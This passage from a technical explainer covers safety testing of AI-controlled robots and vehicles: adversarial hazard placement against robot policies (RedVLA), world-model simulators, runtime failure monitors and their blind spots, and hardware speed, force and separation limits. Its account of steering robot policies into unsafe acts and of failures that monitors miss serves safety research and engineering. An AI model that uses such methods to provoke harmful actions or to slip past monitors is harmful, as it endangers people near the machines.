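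The reward steers the solver away from very unlikely events. Suppose sensor errors follow a bell curve, and two different sequences of ten readings both cause a crash. The first has one error of four standard deviations and nine perfect readings, and the second has an error of one standard deviation in every reading. Their log-probabilities, leaving out a shared constant, are −8 and −5, so the second sequence is about 20 times as probable. An engineer learns more from it because it is more likely to happen on the road.

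The original method, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), searches for failures using Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of disturbance sequences, tries random continuations, and favors branches that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Disturbances such as acceleration can take any value, so the program also limits how quickly it adds new branches. The method treats the simulator as a black box, so it works even on a neural network whose internal workings nobody understands.

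The search finds one probable failure, or a handful, but does not estimate the total failure rate. If a policy has 100,000 rare faults, as in the heavy-tail example, the most probable one may account for a tiny share of all failures. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since the solver may have missed a sequence that leads to failure.

### Dense reinforcement learning for traffic

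In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling to estimate crash rates. They trained neural networks to drive the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles mostly drive normally, but at chosen moments one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Importance sampling then weights the results to correct for how much more often these manoeuvres happen in the tests than in real traffic.

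Almost all driving is uneventful, so Feng and colleagues made their training data "dense" by removing the uneventful moments and joining up the critical ones. They tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the car perceived. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation to 275,000.

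Feng and colleagues say that the speed-up does not bias the estimates. This claim is relative to their traffic model, which they built from recorded driving. If the recordings include no police officers directing traffic by hand, such officers have zero probability in the model, and no weighting can add them.

Researchers have since built on the study. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to make the test environment adaptive. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk map so that the learner gets guidance throughout a run, not only from rare crashes.

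### Placing hazards in front of robot arms

For robot arms, the most direct search so far is Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *RedVLA* (April 2026). It adds one object to a simulated scene and tries to make a VLA do something unsafe with that object. It does not change the instruction or tamper with the camera images, and the original task remains possible.

The researchers first run the policy in the normal scene and record the gripper's path. They use a set of rules to find where the gripper travels, closes, and repeatedly moves up and down, then put a risky object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, in one of these places. They use another vision-language-action model (VLA) to check that the unsafe behaviour can occur.

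The program then adjusts the object's position. It runs the policy again and finds the point on the gripper's path that came closest to the object or, if the aim is to make the robot grasp it, the nearest point where the gripper closed. It moves the object one centimetre towards that point along the horizontal plane:

new position = old position + 1 cm × (direction towards that point)

If the move would push the object into another one, the program halves the step. It repeats this up to ten times and stops once the unsafe behaviour occurs. The program needs only the robot's movements, not the network's weights.

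Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs in LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks used in the camera-fault experiment, with ten attempts per scene. The table shows how often, on average, the target unsafe behaviour occurred and how often the robot completed its task, both as percentages of attempts.

| Model | Unsafe behaviour | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9 | 39.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5 | 44.7 |
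| VLA-Adapter | 89.9 | 48.4 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6 | 45.3 |
| π0 | 93.2 | 54.6 |
| π0.5 | 95.5 | 62.1 |

In one scene, the robot was supposed to pick up a bowl but gripped a knife balanced on its edge and put the knife on the plate. In another, the arm pressed against the tabletop with more than 100 newtons. Unsafe acts that take a single step, such as knocking over a bottle, occurred in over 95% of attempts. Those that require two steps in a set order, such as lighting a stove and then putting a book on it, occurred in 66.1%.

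More capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of normal scenes against 76.5% for the original, but its rate of unsafe behaviour was 25.6 percentage points higher. This is probably because a capable policy reliably reaches the hazard, while a weak one may never get there. In most unsafe attempts, the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects, so the unsafe behaviour did not come only from policies that had broken down completely.

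The researchers also tested the idea on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. They placed a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task.

None of these percentages is a failure rate in ordinary use. The program had moved the hazard until the policy failed, so the scenes are a selection of the worst ones. The rate in use is a sum over all scenes:

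rate = Σ (how often the scene occurs) × (chance of unsafe behaviour in that scene)

RedVLA measures only the chance of unsafe behavior in the scenes it built. Suppose a robot does 60 tasks an hour and behaves unsafely 95.5% of the time in scenes of this kind. If such a scene comes up once in 100,000 tasks, the robot would behave unsafely about once every 1,700 hours, compared with once every 1.7 million hours, within the level d limit, if it comes up once in 100 million. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the real one.

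The danger could also be greater than the result suggests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers only the objects and unsafe acts they listed in advance. Their four categories are damage to belongings, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot, and environmental harm such as fire, which leaves out striking a person.

The researchers also used the unsafe runs to train a guard, a small network that reads π0's internal signals and halts the arm when its risk score gets too high. On tasks like those in its training data, the guard cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% of attempts. On two unfamiliar tasks, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%. Success in normal scenes fell by about 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 10 on unfamiliar ones. These reductions in unsafe behaviour are useful, but the hazards used to test the guard came from the same search that had produced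 its training data.

### Where simulators differ from the world

More simulated runs reduce the random error in an estimate, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. A small mistake about friction can hide a fault completely. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 10-kilogram carton with 110 newtons from each of two fingers. If the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip can support 110 newtons, more than the carton's weight of 98, so the simulated robot never drops it, even in a billion runs. If the real cardboard has a coefficient of 0.4, the grip can support only 88 newtons, and the real robot drops the carton every time.

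Contact is hard to simulate because forces change within milliseconds and depend on the exact shape and softness of both surfaces. Cloth, liquids and human bodies are even harder. Simulated and real results can differ even on simple tabletop tasks, as they did for the arms in the camera-fault experiment.

Simulated sensor data tends to be too clean. Real cameras have glare, dust, motion blur and varying delays, and a policy can respond differently to a rendered image than to a real one even if a person would barely notice the difference. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team says in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that closing this visual gap can take months of expert work.

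Human behaviour may be the hardest thing to simulate accurately, and no equation describes it. Models built from recordings reproduce what people commonly do around ordinary machines, but they contain little about a child who walks up to a humanoid robot to shake its hand, or a driver who has learned that robotaxis always give way.

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality only on events common enough to observe in both, so a simulator that is accurate for ordinary grasps may still be wrong about a one-in-a-million slip. This limitation matters much less for finding failures than for estimating their rate. If a search finds a dangerous movement in simulation, engineers can stage the scene with a dummy hand to see whether it really happens, and they lose an afternoon if it was a false alarm. They can't do the same for a failure that the simulator never produced.

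### World models as test simulators

Since 2025, researchers have been testing policies in learned simulators called world models. A world model is a neural network, usually trained on robot video, that predicts the next camera images from the current images and the robot's planned movement. The policy receives the predicted images as if they were real and chooses its next movement. Researchers don't have to program the physics by hand or build digital copies of the objects.

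These models have become good at ranking policies. The Gemini Robotics team checked predictions from a version of Google's Veo video model against more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot, and the model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its scores for eight policies with a leaderboard based on real trials and found a correlation of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The comparison took 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies.

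A model's predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with the actual rates and still be wrong, for example if it scores every policy 15 points too high. The Veo model's success rates were too low, while those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high, so no single correction would work for both. *PrimeSim* (2026) comes closest, with an average gap of 2.8 points across eight policies, although it measured the gap against a conventional simulator rather than real trials. Even that gap is 28,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million.

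World models are least accurate at predicting failures, which matter most in safety testing. They learn mainly from successful demonstrations and tend to show success where the real attempt failed. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the model's video showed a clean lift of a milk carton that the real robot had failed to lift. Training on failures helps only partly. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), it reduced this bias by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the scores of actions that actually succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a simulator.

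*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. In simulated two-armed tasks, success rates in the best model correlated at 0.597 with those in the reference simulator. A second run of the simulator correlated at 0.942 with the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall. The best model's correlation is much lower than RoboWorld's, probably in part because it compares policies within each task, whereas a leaderboard averages over many tasks and lets errors cancel out. The models' estimates of how often each policy made planning mistakes and how often it fumbled the movement were also off by 16 to 34 points on average.

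The same researchers looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start to fail. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the effect. A developer relying on them would overestimate how well the policy tolerates such changes.

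World models can still help engineers find hazards, because they can check each hazard on a real robot. The Gemini Robotics team used an image editor to add dangerous objects and human hands to photographs of a robot's table, then ran the policy in the Veo model. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. Veo predicts images but not forces, so it couldn't show whether the touch would have hurt. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, too short to reveal a hazard that builds up over minutes.

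## Detecting a failing controller while it runs

Simulation and staged tests miss some failures, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the controller in use and raises an alarm when the controller seems to be failing. The alarm is useful only if it comes before the dangerous movement and if false alarms are rare enough that someone can act on every alarm.

### What a monitor can observe

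A monitor can check the policy's inputs, its commands, or its activations (the numbers the network computes between input and command). It can also estimate progress on the task. Many policies generate actions partly at random, so the monitor can run the network several times on the same images and compare the resulting actions. Each of these signals misses some failures.

| What the monitor reads | Failures it can reveal | Failures that leave no trace |
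|---|---|---|
| Images and joint readings | Unfamiliar objects or positions, a black image | Mistakes in familiar scenes, a frozen image that looks normal |
| Internal activations | Situations that resemble earlier failures | Events too small to change the activations |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | Indecision about what to do next | A wrong action that the policy chooses every time |
| Commands | Oscillating or jerky movement | Smooth movement towards the wrong place |
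| Progress on the task | Stalling, repeated failed grasps | Harm done while the task stays on schedule |

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that combines two scores. It needs no examples of failure, which is a practical advantage because making a real robot fail on purpose can damage it.

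One score measures how unfamiliar the input is, using two networks. The first has random weights and is never trained, so it turns each encoded image into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers on data from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small for familiar inputs and larger for unfamiliar ones.

The other score measures disagreement. The policy generates between 30 and 256 action chunks from the same observation, and FIPER sorts the predicted gripper positions into small cells of space. For each step of the chunk it computes the entropy:

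E = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in a cell. If half of 32 samples land in one cell to the left of a cup and half in one cell to its right, the entropy is 1 bit. If every sample lands in a different cell, the entropy is 5 bits. Measuring how far apart the samples lie would be misleading, because two tight groups on either side of a cup may both be good paths.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a recent window, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

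### Conformal calibration

A threshold that is too low causes constant false alarms, and one that is too high misses failures. Conformal calibration sets it from successful runs:

1. Collect M successful runs.
2. Record the highest score in each run and sort these M values from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, δ.
4. Use value number k as the threshold, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

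With 50 runs and a δ of 10%, k is 46. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. The argument works however the network computes the score.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover detection. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it and catch hardly any failures. With ten successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee is 1 in 11, and guaranteeing a 1% rate requires at least 99 runs. The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs engineers might have collected, and for one particular set the true rate could easily be 14%.

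The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. A new warehouse or a heavier payload can raise the scores of successful runs. In tests of FIPER, Römer and colleagues averaged their results over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so false alarms should have occurred in at most about 5.5% of successful runs. With a conformal threshold that varied during a run, they occurred in 16%, probably because many test runs used altered objects and positions that the calibration runs did not contain. The researchers also trained and calibrated FIPER on the same runs, which violates an assumption of the strict proof.

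In three of the five test tasks, simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped block into place. In the other two, a real Franka arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table, with only 20 test runs each. With the conformal threshold, FIPER caught 72% of failures, on average 47% of the way through the maximum run length. A more sensitive threshold without the conformal guarantee caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

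### Learning from past failures

*SAFE* (2025) reads the activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model just before the model turns them into actions. A network of one or two layers converts them into a failure score. The training runs include both successes and failures, and each is labelled only with how it ended, not when it went wrong. The simpler version adds up the scores from each step, while another uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

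The researchers measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. In LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks, a failed run always continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers scored all runs of a task over the same length of time.

In the real-world test, a Franka arm running a variant of π0 performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The simpler version of *SAFE* scored 87% on tasks it had trained on and 64% on three it had not. Calibration was also worse on new tasks. In three of five sets of experiments, false alarms exceeded the rate it was meant to guarantee.

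In one simulated experiment, with the threshold set for 15% false alarms, the monitor flagged 40% of failures after the first time step. The arm had barely moved by then, so the score must have depended mostly on the scene and the instruction. These early warnings were predictions that an attempt would be hard, not detections of a mistake.

### Reading only the commands

Gupta compared three policies using a monitor that uses only their commands, so it doesn't need access to the network. It takes about 13 microseconds per step. One of its measures is the direction-reversal rate, the share of joint commands that change sign from one step to the next. The table gives the ROC-AUC for predicting failure, in per cent, from 100 simulated runs each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT.

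| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 93 | 79 | 91 |
| Jerk | 88 | 41 | 69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 69 | 41 | 52 |

Of these measures, reversals were the best sign of failure for every policy, while speed violations were little better than guessing for two of them. With Diffusion Policy, runs with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements. A speed limit can still reduce injuries, even if breaking it is a poor sign of failure.

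Gupta calculated each measure over a whole run, so the results don't include warning times or a detection rate at a fixed threshold. A robot arm may start moving back and forth only after it has dropped something. In that case, the reversal rate would correctly identify the failed run but give no warning of the drop.

### Measuring progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the activations to estimate how much of a task remains. They fit a linear formula to successful demonstrations, which label themselves: a moment three quarters of the way through has a quarter remaining. At runtime, the monitor compares the estimate with the clock:

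score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the formula estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. A high enough score triggers the alarm.

The researchers tested π0.5 on six simulated tasks, with 300 successful and 300 failed runs, and compared their monitor with both versions of *SAFE*. The table shows the percentage of failures each monitor had detected by a given point in the run, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

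| Monitor | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 | 60% of run |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 | 75% of run |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 | 53% of run |

They all caught less than two fifths of the failures by the halfway point. Progress Probes performed similarly to the others without needing the 300 additional failed runs that *SAFE* used for training. Its ROC-AUC was only slightly lower on new tasks, at 90%, compared with 91% when it had trained on all six tasks. In the same comparison, the ROC-AUC of FIPER's unfamiliarity score fell from 87% to 66%, as one would expect, because a new task makes the input unfamiliar whether or not the policy can do it. The ROC-AUC of FIPER's disagreement score did not fall.

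Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 attempts at each of six tasks on a real Franka arm and measured how well their monitor, Progress Probes, separated failed moments from normal ones. It scored 92% for moving an open bag of candy and 87% for stacking blocks, but 26% for pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations. Yet when they trained the monitor only on other tasks, it scored 84% on the beans. Such a large difference suggests that 20 attempts are too few to judge a single task.

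### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot fails in one run out of 10,000, and its monitor catches 95% of failures but also raises false alarms in 1% of successful runs. In a million runs, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 successful runs, so about 1 alarm in 106 is real. If the robot works nonstop at 60 runs an hour, it has a false alarm about every 100 minutes and a real one about once a week.

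This problem doesn't show up in research tests because so many of their runs fail. Half of the simulated runs in the Progress Probes test failed, so with 64% detection and 5% false alarms, 93% of the alarms were real. If one run in 10,000 failed, about one in 780 of the same monitor's alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real in the earlier example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal calibration would take at least 10,500 successful runs under the conditions of use.

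Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. A brief pause every 100 minutes is acceptable for a robot, but a person who has to investigate 105 false alarms for each real one will probably stop looking carefully. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates each monitor together with the action that its alarm triggers. It restores the robot and the policy to a saved state and measures whether intervening at that point would have helped.

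If every failure in the example is dangerous, the robot creates a hazard every 167 hours without the monitor. A monitor that catches 95% of them in time lengthens this to 3,333 hours, but the missed failures still create hazards 300 times more often than the level d limit allows. To support the 95% figure by the 3/n rule, a developer would have to observe about 60 failures, with the monitor catching every one. That would take 600,000 ordinary runs, or a set of staged failures that may not resemble the real ones.

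### From warning time to distance

Detection times in these experiments count from the start of a task, so they are not warning times. An alarm 12 seconds into a task is early if the arm would have hit someone at 15 seconds, and useless if it hit them at 11. What matters is how far the machine travels between the first sign of trouble and a complete stop:

d = vτ + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) applies this formula to a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second. With a delay of a quarter of a second, gentle braking and a 20-centimetre margin, the robot needs 95 centimetres of clear space. If a pallet hides everything beyond 80 centimetres, the robot is moving too fast. Although Or runs a company in this field, the calculation is standard physics.

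The table shows the formula's results, without a margin, for the unloaded arm from the earlier examples, which brakes at 10 m/s², and for a car braking hard on a dry road at 7 m/s².

| Delay before braking | Arm at 1 m/s | Car at 30 mph | Car at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.15 m | 14 m | 63 m |
| 0.8 seconds | 0.85 m | 24 m | 84 m |
| 3 seconds | 3.05 m | 53 m | 147 m |

A delay of 0.8 seconds is realistic for a monitor that reads activations, because π0 can go that long between updates. *OGAM* (2026) monitors the parts of the image that most influence a VLA's output, and stops the robot when a warning sign has lasted three seconds. In tests of four VLAs with reworded instructions, it stopped 87 to 100% of failing runs and only 3 to 5% of successful ones, with median stopping times of 5 to 12 seconds. Those are good results for preventing a robot from finishing the wrong task.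 But an arm moving at one metre a second could cross its whole workspace in three seconds, so the monitor would be far too slow to protect a person's hand in its path.

The same warning time helps a slow machine much more than a fast one. Suppose an alarm comes half a second before contact and braking starts at once. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second has 50 centimetres left and needs only 5 to stop. A car at 30 mph has 6.7 metres left but needs 12.8 to stop, so it hits at about 21 mph. The car would need almost a full second of warning to stop in time, and more than two seconds at 65 mph.

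A monitor can gain time by judging an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how a proposed action will change the situation, then scores the predicted result for signs of failure. This helps only when the failure can be predicted from what the cameras show at that moment.

### Separate guardrails and shared blind spots

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that robots running large pretrained models need separate modules to monitor them and intervene. It divides the modules' task into action safety (whether a movement is feasible and within limits), decision safety (whether it makes sense in context) and human-centred safety (whether it fits people's intentions and expectations). Keeping the modules separate lets engineers test each one by itself and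 add a check, such as whether a knife is pointing at someone, without retraining the policy.

However, a separate program can make the same mistakes as the policy it monitors. FIPER reuses the policy's own image encoder. If that encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a glass door and an open doorway, the policy may drive into the glass, and the unfamiliarity score will stay low. This is what Or calls a silent failure: the machine acts confidently on wrong information about its surroundings, and no component reports a fault. The failures that *OGAM* missed fit this pattern. In most of them, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

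A monitor loses much of its benefit if even a modest share of the policy's failures have causes that also stop the monitor from detecting them. If a monitor misses 5% of failures, whatever their cause, it reduces a failure rate of one in 10,000 to an undetected failure rate of one in 200,000. If a fifth of the failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, it misses all of those and 5% of the rest. That is 24% of all failures, so the undetected failure rate is about one in 42,000. Adding another monitor that reads the same activations would barely help. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting among the outputs of several flight programs.

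The training labels also cause these monitors to miss some movements that should trigger an alarm. The monitors learn what is normal from successful runs, or learn to separate successes from failures. A run with a sweeping elbow still counts as a success if the robot completes the task, so calibrating on such runs raises the alarm threshold for that movement.

The objection applies most to monitors that depend on the policy's own cameras and activations, and much less to a guardrail with its own source of information. A counter attached to each camera frame would reveal a frozen image immediately, and a force sensor in the wrist can register a contact that no camera shows. Activations are still useful for catching ordinary task failures, since they gave the best results in the simulated comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues and monitoring them adds almost no overhead, but a claim about injuries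 needs independent sensors.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* also proposes designing the layers together and aligning their internal representations to make the guardrails faster and less cautious. If that means sharing the policy's representations, it could bring back the blind spots that separation was meant to remove. It would also make the modules less separate, because retraining the policy changes its activations and engineers would have to recalibrate every monitor that reads them.

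## Limiting speed, force and distance whatever the model commands

A monitor protects people only from failures it detects. Engineers therefore also limit what the machine can do, and these limits apply even when no failure has been detected. The simplest limits need no information about the scene. Others depend on measuring where people are and loosen when nobody is close, so they are only as reliable as that measurement.

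### Limits that need no view of the scene

A fence keeps people out of a robot arm's reach, and an interlock on the gate cuts power to the motors when someone opens it. The policy's computations cannot affect either. But nobody can work beside the robot, and a worker who has to go in twenty times a shift has a reason to tape the interlock shut.

A torque limit caps how hard a joint can push. In the clamping example, a wrong target 40 degrees beyond a trapped hand made the joint press with a torque of 70 newton metres, which is a force of 140 newtons half a metre from the joint. If the motor could supply only 30 newton metres, the same wrong target would produce 60 newtons at that distance. The protection is weaker closer to the joint, because 30 newton metres produces 300 newtons ten centimetres from it. A torque limit also does little to reduce the initial impact, whose energy comes from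 mass already moving.

The torque limit must be high enough for the arm to hold its load. Holding 10 kilograms at 80 centimetres from the shoulder takes 78 newton metres, so an arm limited to 30 newton metres could not lift it. Some robots instead limit the difference between the measured torque and the torque that gravity and the planned movement should require. This limit can be much tighter, but it depends on a correct payload setting.

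Building an arm lighter reduces its effective mass in a collision. Under the contact model described earlier, an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts may touch a person's chest at up to 0.84 metres a second, compared with 0.54 for the 30-kilogram arm. Carrying a 10-kilogram load would lower the lighter arm's limit to 0.54 as well. Light arms built for work near people also cost 50% to over 100% more than ordinary industrial robots, and are slower and less repeatable, according to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*.

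Most industrial arms can also enforce speed and position limits. A speed limit stops the arm if the gripper moves faster than, say, 0.25 metres a second, and a position limit stops it at an invisible wall. Since the arm can't stop instantly, engineers place the wall short of the real boundary. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the example arm moving at one metre a second needs 15 centimetres to stop when empty and 18 with a 10-kilogram load. Engineers also have to account for the load's shape, or a long plank will pass through the wall while the gripper stays behind it.

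### Why the limits run on separate hardware

Engineers call such a limit safety-rated if its manufacturer has shown that it meets a target such as level d. In a typical design, two processors independently measure the joint and calculate its speed. If either speed is too high, or if the two disagree, the safety circuit cuts power and applies the brakes. The computer that runs the policy cannot override the safety circuit.

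If one computer ran both the policy and the safety program that enforces the limit, a crash or an overheated chip could disable both. Running them on separate computers also keeps the safety program small enough to analyse line by line, and its record of failure-free hours stays valid when the developer retrains the policy.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that ISO 13849-1 and the general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, require designers to use worst-case execution times and to allow for hardware faults. Worst-case times are much easier to establish for a short program on a dedicated processor than for a large network on a graphics chip shared with other programs.

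A speed limiter can work even when the policy is imperfect. Suppose a policy commands a dangerous speed once an hour, which would be unacceptable without a limiter. If the limiter fails less than once in every million times it is needed, the robot will move at a dangerous speed less than once per million hours on average. However, the limiter does not prevent wrong movements at permitted speeds.

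### Keeping a distance from people

A robot that works fast or carries heavy loads can't rely on gentle contact, so it has to stop before anyone reaches it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* reports the view of Veo Robotics, a company that sells such a system, that the method suits standard industrial robots because it restricts their speed, payload and grippers less than force limiting does. External sensors do the monitoring, as Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain. The robot may keep moving only while the person is further away than:

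S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, here with constant speeds, and its terms are:

- v_h, the speed at which the person approaches the robot
- T_r, the time the system takes to detect the person and start braking
- T_s, the time the robot then takes to stop
- v_r, the speed at which the robot approaches the person
- S_s, the distance the robot covers while braking
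- C, how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds
- Z_d and Z_r, the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The next two together are the distance the robot covers, and the rest are margins.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards the example arm, which is moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the empty arm then takes 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. The person walks 48 centimetres in those 0.3 seconds, and the arm moves 20 centimetres before it starts to brake. Reach adds 85 centimetres, and error in the person's position adds 10. The robot's own position error is typically a tenth of a millimetre, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, so we can ignore it.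 The required distance is 0.48 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.10, or 1.68 metres.

An extra 0.2 seconds of detection delay adds 0.52 metres to the required separation distance, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second. Relying on a policy that updates every 0.8 seconds, instead of a scanner that responds in 0.2 seconds, would add 1.56 metres.

A load increases both the arm's stopping time and its stopping distance, and the formula includes both. With 10 kilograms in the gripper, the arm takes 0.17 seconds and 8.3 centimetres to stop, which raises the required distance from 1.68 to 1.82 metres. Three quarters of the increase comes from the person walking for longer while the arm stops. If the loaded arm is moving downwards, it takes 0.48 seconds and 24 centimetres to stop, and the required distance grows to 2.48 metres.

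Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest speed for a given distance.

| Distance to the person | Top speed, empty | Top speed with 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 m or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.59 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.65 m/s | 1.27 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.53 m/s | 1.95 m/s |

The load reduces the permitted speed by about 23% at each distance. The first row restricts a household robot more, because the robot has to stand still whenever someone is within 1.27 metres, so nobody can hand it a cup while it moves. For closer work, engineers have to use the contact limits described earlier.

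Many factories don't vary the robot's speed. According to *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), engineers often calculate one worst-case distance from the robot's top speed and load, and install a scanner or light curtain beyond it, which wastes floor space. A system that recalculates the distance as people move wastes less space. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues used laser scanners to measure the position and speed of anything moving near the robot, and stopped or restarted the robot according to the distance formula.

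The scanners can't detect someone standing behind a pallet. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) extended a tracking system to keep track of hidden areas. The most cautious response is to assume that somebody is about to walk out of each one, but the robot may then spend much of the day moving slowly past pallets with nobody behind them.

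A robot can also save time by telling people apart from carts and other robots, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* investigates. It can then keep working at speed when a cart delivers parts. But this adds a new danger, since the robot won't slow down for a worker whom the software has classified as a cart.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

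In the Simplex design, a capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a simple, verified one is ready to take over. Lui Sha described the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

A third component, the switch, selects which controller is in charge. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex one kept control for one more step, because waiting until the machine reached a dangerous state would be too late.

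Suppose a wheeled robot moves towards a wall at 1 metre a second, the simple controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the switch selects the policy or the simple controller ten times a second. If the robot holds its speed, it covers 10 centimetres before the next selection and needs another 12.5 to stop, or 22.5 in total. But the policy might accelerate. At 2 metres per second squared, the robot would cover 11 centimetres, reach 1.2 metres a second, and then need another 18 centimetres to stop. The switch therefore has to select the simple controller whenever the wall is within 29 centimetres.

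Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard practice for it, F3269. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, is an example in which the pilot is the unverified controller. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up, and compares it with a terrain map. It takes control only when further delay would make the recovery too late, so pilots can still fly low on purpose.

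Simplex works best if a simple controller can always bring the machine to safety. Braking is enough for a slow cart on a level floor, but a walking robot can't simply cut power, and choosing a suitable fallback for it is a separate problem. The switch also relies on accurate sensor data, and verifying the simple controller does not verify the sensors used to decide when to switch to it.

### Control barrier functions

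A Simplex switch replaces the policy's command completely. A control barrier function can instead correct the command slightly while a person is still some distance away, and brake fully only at the limit. Engineers call a component like this a safety filter.

For a machine moving towards a stationary person, a suitable function is:

h = d − v²/(2a)

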